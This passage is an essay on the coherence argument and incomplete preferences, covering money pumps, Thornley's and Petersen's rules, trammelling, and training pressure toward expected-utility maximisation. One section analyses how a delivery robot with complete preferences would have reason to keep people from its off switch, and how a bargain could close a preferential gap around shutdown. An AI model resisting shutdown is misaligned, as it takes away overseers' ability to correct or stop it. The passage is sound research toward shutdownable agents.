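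Thornley himself objects to the first step of the argument. That step needs a theorem that agents who don't maximise expected utility are open to dominated outcomes, and he argues that none of the theorems people cite for it establishes this.

In the best known of them, John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles and certain outcomes fit an expected-utility function exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms.

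| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | If the agent prefers A to B, it prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B, when both gambles otherwise give the same thing |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse |

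Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation, so each of its axioms would need a separate money pump, with its own assumptions. Nor is the Dutch-book theorem enough, because it restricts an agent's credences but not its preferences. The complete class theorem establishes, roughly, that an undominated policy for acting on observations must maximise expected utility under some set of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake back to Omohundro, who claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the absence of weaknesses but overlooked completeness and continuity.

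Thornley argues that completeness isn't trivial. An agent with two options has to do something, but it can choose one without ranking them. Suppose a woman can't decide between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. But she may well find the egg and a dollar just as hard to compare with the album. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and a person who has one has incomplete preferences.

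Now suppose that she owns the egg, and that a dealer will make her two offers, which she knows about in advance.

| Offer | If she refuses | If she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Swap the egg for the album | Egg, nothing paid | Offer 2 follows |
| 2. Swap the album for the egg and pay $1 | Album, nothing paid | Egg, $1 paid |

She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so she might accept the first offer. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg with a dollar less, so she might accept the second too. She would then have paid a dollar to get her own egg back. Unlike the tenant, whose preferences required her to pay, this woman can refuse either offer without acting against any preference.

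Under Thornley's proposed rule, she never chooses anything worse than an option she has already turned down. When she swaps the egg for the album, she turns down the egg. Having the egg and a dollar less is worse than having the egg, so she refuses to trade back and keeps the album.

The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes made her act against her preferences. Thornley proves that it doesn't, provided that her preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she reasons by backward induction. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. She prefers B, but the rule forbids it because it is worse than A, so she has to take C. Since her preferences are transitive, C is also worse than A. If she had looked ahead, she would have seen that turning down A could only get her something worse, and she would have taken A.

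Like Cubitt and Sugden's result, the rule shows that an agent can be safe without meeting the usual conditions of consistency. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they lose their force against an agent with gaps. (Gustafsson's argument against cycles like the tenant's doesn't depend on it.)

Shah replied that every theorem has assumptions, and offered a small theorem of his own. It concerns a program that has a price for moving from any flat to any other. If nobody can profit by leading the program through a cycle of moves, and it would pay to move from C to B and from B to A, then it must demand payment to move from A to C. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, and that a program with a price for every move has complete preferences from the start. Shah agreed about this assumption.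 Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or had only simplified.

### A money pump for the undecided

Gustafsson agrees that the two-offer scheme doesn't force anyone to pay. In his 2022 book, he constructs a longer scheme that he thinks does. The woman again owns the egg, and a dollar or two is never enough to make her prefer the egg to the album or the album to the egg. The dealer makes up to four offers and stops as soon as she accepts one.

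| Offer | What she has if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to end the offers | Egg, $1 paid |
| 2. Pay $2 to end the offers | Egg, $2 paid |
| 3. Swap the egg for the album | Album, nothing paid |
| 4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1 | Album, $1 paid |

If she refuses all four, she keeps the egg for free. Gustafsson assumes that she is cautious, meaning that she avoids a choice that might turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better.

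At the fourth offer, she might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the album and a dollar less, which is worse than taking the album now. It could also leave her with the egg, but she doesn't prefer that to the album, so she takes the album. At the second offer, she is choosing between the egg for $2 and the album, and again might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore lead her to pay $2 for the egg instead of $1. It could also get her the album, but she doesn't prefer that to the egg for $1, so she pays the dollar.

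Thornley's rule stops this too. Once she has refused the album, she won't take the album with a dollar less, and once she has refused to pay $1, she won't pay $2. So if she refuses the first offer, she can only end up with the egg or the album, with all her money intact, and she has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson regards Thornley's rule as a mild version of resolute choice and rejects both for the same reason. He argues that the free album is gone by the fourth offer, so it shouldn't affect her choice. In a discussion with Thornley, he added that the wish to avoid money pumps can't be her reason for adopting the rule, because she could also avoid them by completing her preferences.

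Thornley replied that he was discussing what machines will do. If a machine can avoid the loss in two ways, knowing that it avoids the loss doesn't tell us which way it uses. This seems right as a point about prediction. A program can keep a list of the options it has refused, and this will work whether or not Gustafsson would call the program rational. But it doesn't follow that training would produce such a program.

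### Pressure to close the gaps

Thornley is interested in gaps in preferences because of the problem of building a useful machine that doesn't resist being shut down. As Thornley explains in a LessWrong comment, a useful machine has to prefer some plans to others. Suppose a delivery robot prefers delivering eleven parcels to delivering ten. If its preferences are complete and transitive, and it is indifferent between delivering ten and shutting down, it must prefer delivering eleven to shutting down, which gives it a reason to keep people away from the off switch. A robot with gaps could prefer eleven parcels to ten without ranking either against shutting down.

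This would be of little use if the gaps closed as the robot made more decisions, and a rule like Thornley's can make them appear to close. After the woman has turned down the egg for the album, she refuses every offer of the egg with a dollar less. Someone who saw only these refusals would think she had come to prefer the album. Researchers call the worry that the gaps will close "trammelling".

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen proves results about both the losses and the trammelling. The paper starts from a claim by John Wentworth and David Lorell that gaps lead agents to choose dominated strategies. Petersen's rule is close to Thornley's. Among the plans that are acceptable from its current position, the agent rules out any that was worse than another plan at an earlier point.

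An agent that follows this rule and knows what its choices lead to never ends up with something worse than it could have had. Its preferences needn't be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. A corresponding result holds under uncertainty if the agent also uses backward induction, even if the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Backward induction without the rule doesn't guarantee this.

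On trammelling, Petersen first considers agents that know which decisions they may face. Such an agent chooses a whole plan at the start, and its later choices only carry out that plan. Petersen compares it to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it always preferred hay.

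An agent might also meet options it had never thought of. For decisions without chance events, Petersen proves that no gaps in the agent's preferences close if no new options appear. If new options do appear, some gaps may close in practice, but others always remain, because the number of options that the agent can't rank against one another sets a permanent limit.

One reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the proposal moves all the trammelling to the first step, while admitting to possibly having missed something. A committee shows what this could mean. Suppose that two members each have a veto, so the committee prefers a change only if both do. Tomorrow, a coin toss will decide which of two proposals arrives. One is worth 10 to the first member and costs the second 2, and the other does the reverse. If the members wait, one of them will veto whichever proposal comes,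 and both get nothing. If they agree today to accept either proposal, each can expect

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4

Both prefer this plan, so by Petersen's rule the committee adopts it and keeps to it. Tomorrow it will accept a proposal that, considered alone, it couldn't have ranked against the status quo. It behaves just like a committee that has complete preferences and adds up its members' gains. Nobody has lost anything, but the gap has had no effect since the first step. For the delivery robot, the danger would be a similar bargain that covered the switch.

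Defenders of completeness also argue that anyone who can build a capable agent with gaps in its preferences could as easily build one without them, and wouldn't need the extra rule. This may be true, but designers who want a machine that people can switch off would have a reason to include both the gaps and the rule.

An agent that carelessly fills gaps in its preferences can also become easier to exploit. Suppose it can't rank three options and tosses a coin for each pair. Two of the eight possible results are cycles, so it has a one-in-four chance of ending up with preferences like the tenant's. With ten options there are 120 groups of three, and on average about 30 of them will form cycles. The agent could avoid cycles by working out a single ranking, but that may take a lot of computation, and until it finishes, it may be safer leaving the gaps unfilled.

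The most recent work on gaps concerns what rationality requires of people who have them. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then tapes a dollar to the left box. The woman doesn't know which box holds which. Both boxes give her an even chance of the egg or the album, but the left one comes with a dollar, so it seems obvious that she should take it. Yet one could also argue that she may take the right box, because she is choosing either between the egg plus a dollar and the album, or between the album plus a dollar and the egg, and she has no preference in either case.

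Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that she must prefer the left box. If they are right, she can still leave the egg and the album unranked, but that doesn't justify ignoring a free dollar. Their argument is about rational preference, so it doesn't settle what a trained machine would do.

### What incoherence would cost a machine

Bales rejects the argument from exploitation as it stands, partly because nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate continuity. Suppose a machine is unwilling to accept any risk of a particular disaster. It will pay a cent to remove even a one-in-a-billion chance of it. This looks extravagant, but it isn't a sure loss, because the cent buys a little safety. Bales thinks a capable machine might behave like this if, for example, it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.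 A swindler who promised to prevent such suffering for 100 pounds might still get nothing, because the machine could doubt the promise and look for a better use for the money.

He also doubts that capable machines will always avoid money pumps. Companies face fierce competition, but many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If one director ranked the tenant's flats by rent, another by size and the third by commute, the board would have the same cyclic preferences as she does. Since companies with such boards survive, either the cycles rarely cost them much or voting has advantages that make up for the cost.

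Jesse Clifton and a co-author argue in a forum post that Dutch-book arguments and others like them show only that someone is disposed to choose a dominated strategy, not that anyone will exploit this. Bales adds that coherence is poor protection against exploiters, because they can also lie, make threats or trade on better information, as the meteorologist did with the woman who bought a rain ticket.

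Removing incoherence also takes effort that developers could instead spend on teaching a trading program more about markets, which might save it more money. Exact expected-utility maximisation can take an impossible amount of computation unless the machine describes the world very coarsely.

A machine might even have a reason to preserve its own cycles. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it is designing its successor. To break the cycle, it could make the successor prefer A to C. But the successor would then pay to exchange C for A, and by the present machine's preferences this is paying to make things worse. (The reasoning assumes that the machine cares about which outcomes happen, not about who brings them about.)

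Some of these considerations may be weaker for software than for companies or people. Bales notes that an exploiter might obtain a machine's source code. There may also be a million copies of the same program, and an exploiter who finds a cycle in one could use it against all the others. The search would therefore be worth much more than the letting agent's search for one tenant's preferences.

Bales concludes that the risk of exploitation will push machines towards expected-utility maximisation, but not necessarily very far. The push should be strongest in situations that machines often meet and where exploitation is a serious threat. Yudkowsky suggested something similar in 2015 about machines' dealings with humans. Defenders of the original argument can accept this, since their main warning is that people shouldn't count on incoherence to make a powerful machine controllable.

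How strongly training pushes an agent towards coherence depends on how much the agent loses to exploitation during training. Suppose developers train a trading program to maximise its average profit, and the program has a cycle in its preferences that costs it 30 euros whenever somebody exploits it. If this happens in one training episode in 100,000, the cycle costs an average of 0.03 cents per episode. A slightly better price forecast that earned one cent per episode would be worth over 30 times as much as removing the cycle, so training would favour the forecast if only one of the two improvements were possible. If traders discovered the cycle after the program's release and exploited it in one dealing in a hundred, the average cost would rise to 30 cents. Training can therefore leave a fault that later becomes expensive, and the developers would have to notice the losses and retrain the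 program to remove it.

The language models that Filbry and colleagues tested were much more coherent within one chat than across separate chats, which fits the idea that coherence can be local. But their experiment didn't vary the training, so it can't show whether exploitation would have changed the result. A direct test would train two copies of the same program, one among traders who exploit its preference cycles, and then offer both goods that neither had traded before. If the exploited copy were coherent only about the goods it had lost money on, exploitation would have removed particular cycles without producing a general expected-utility maximiser.
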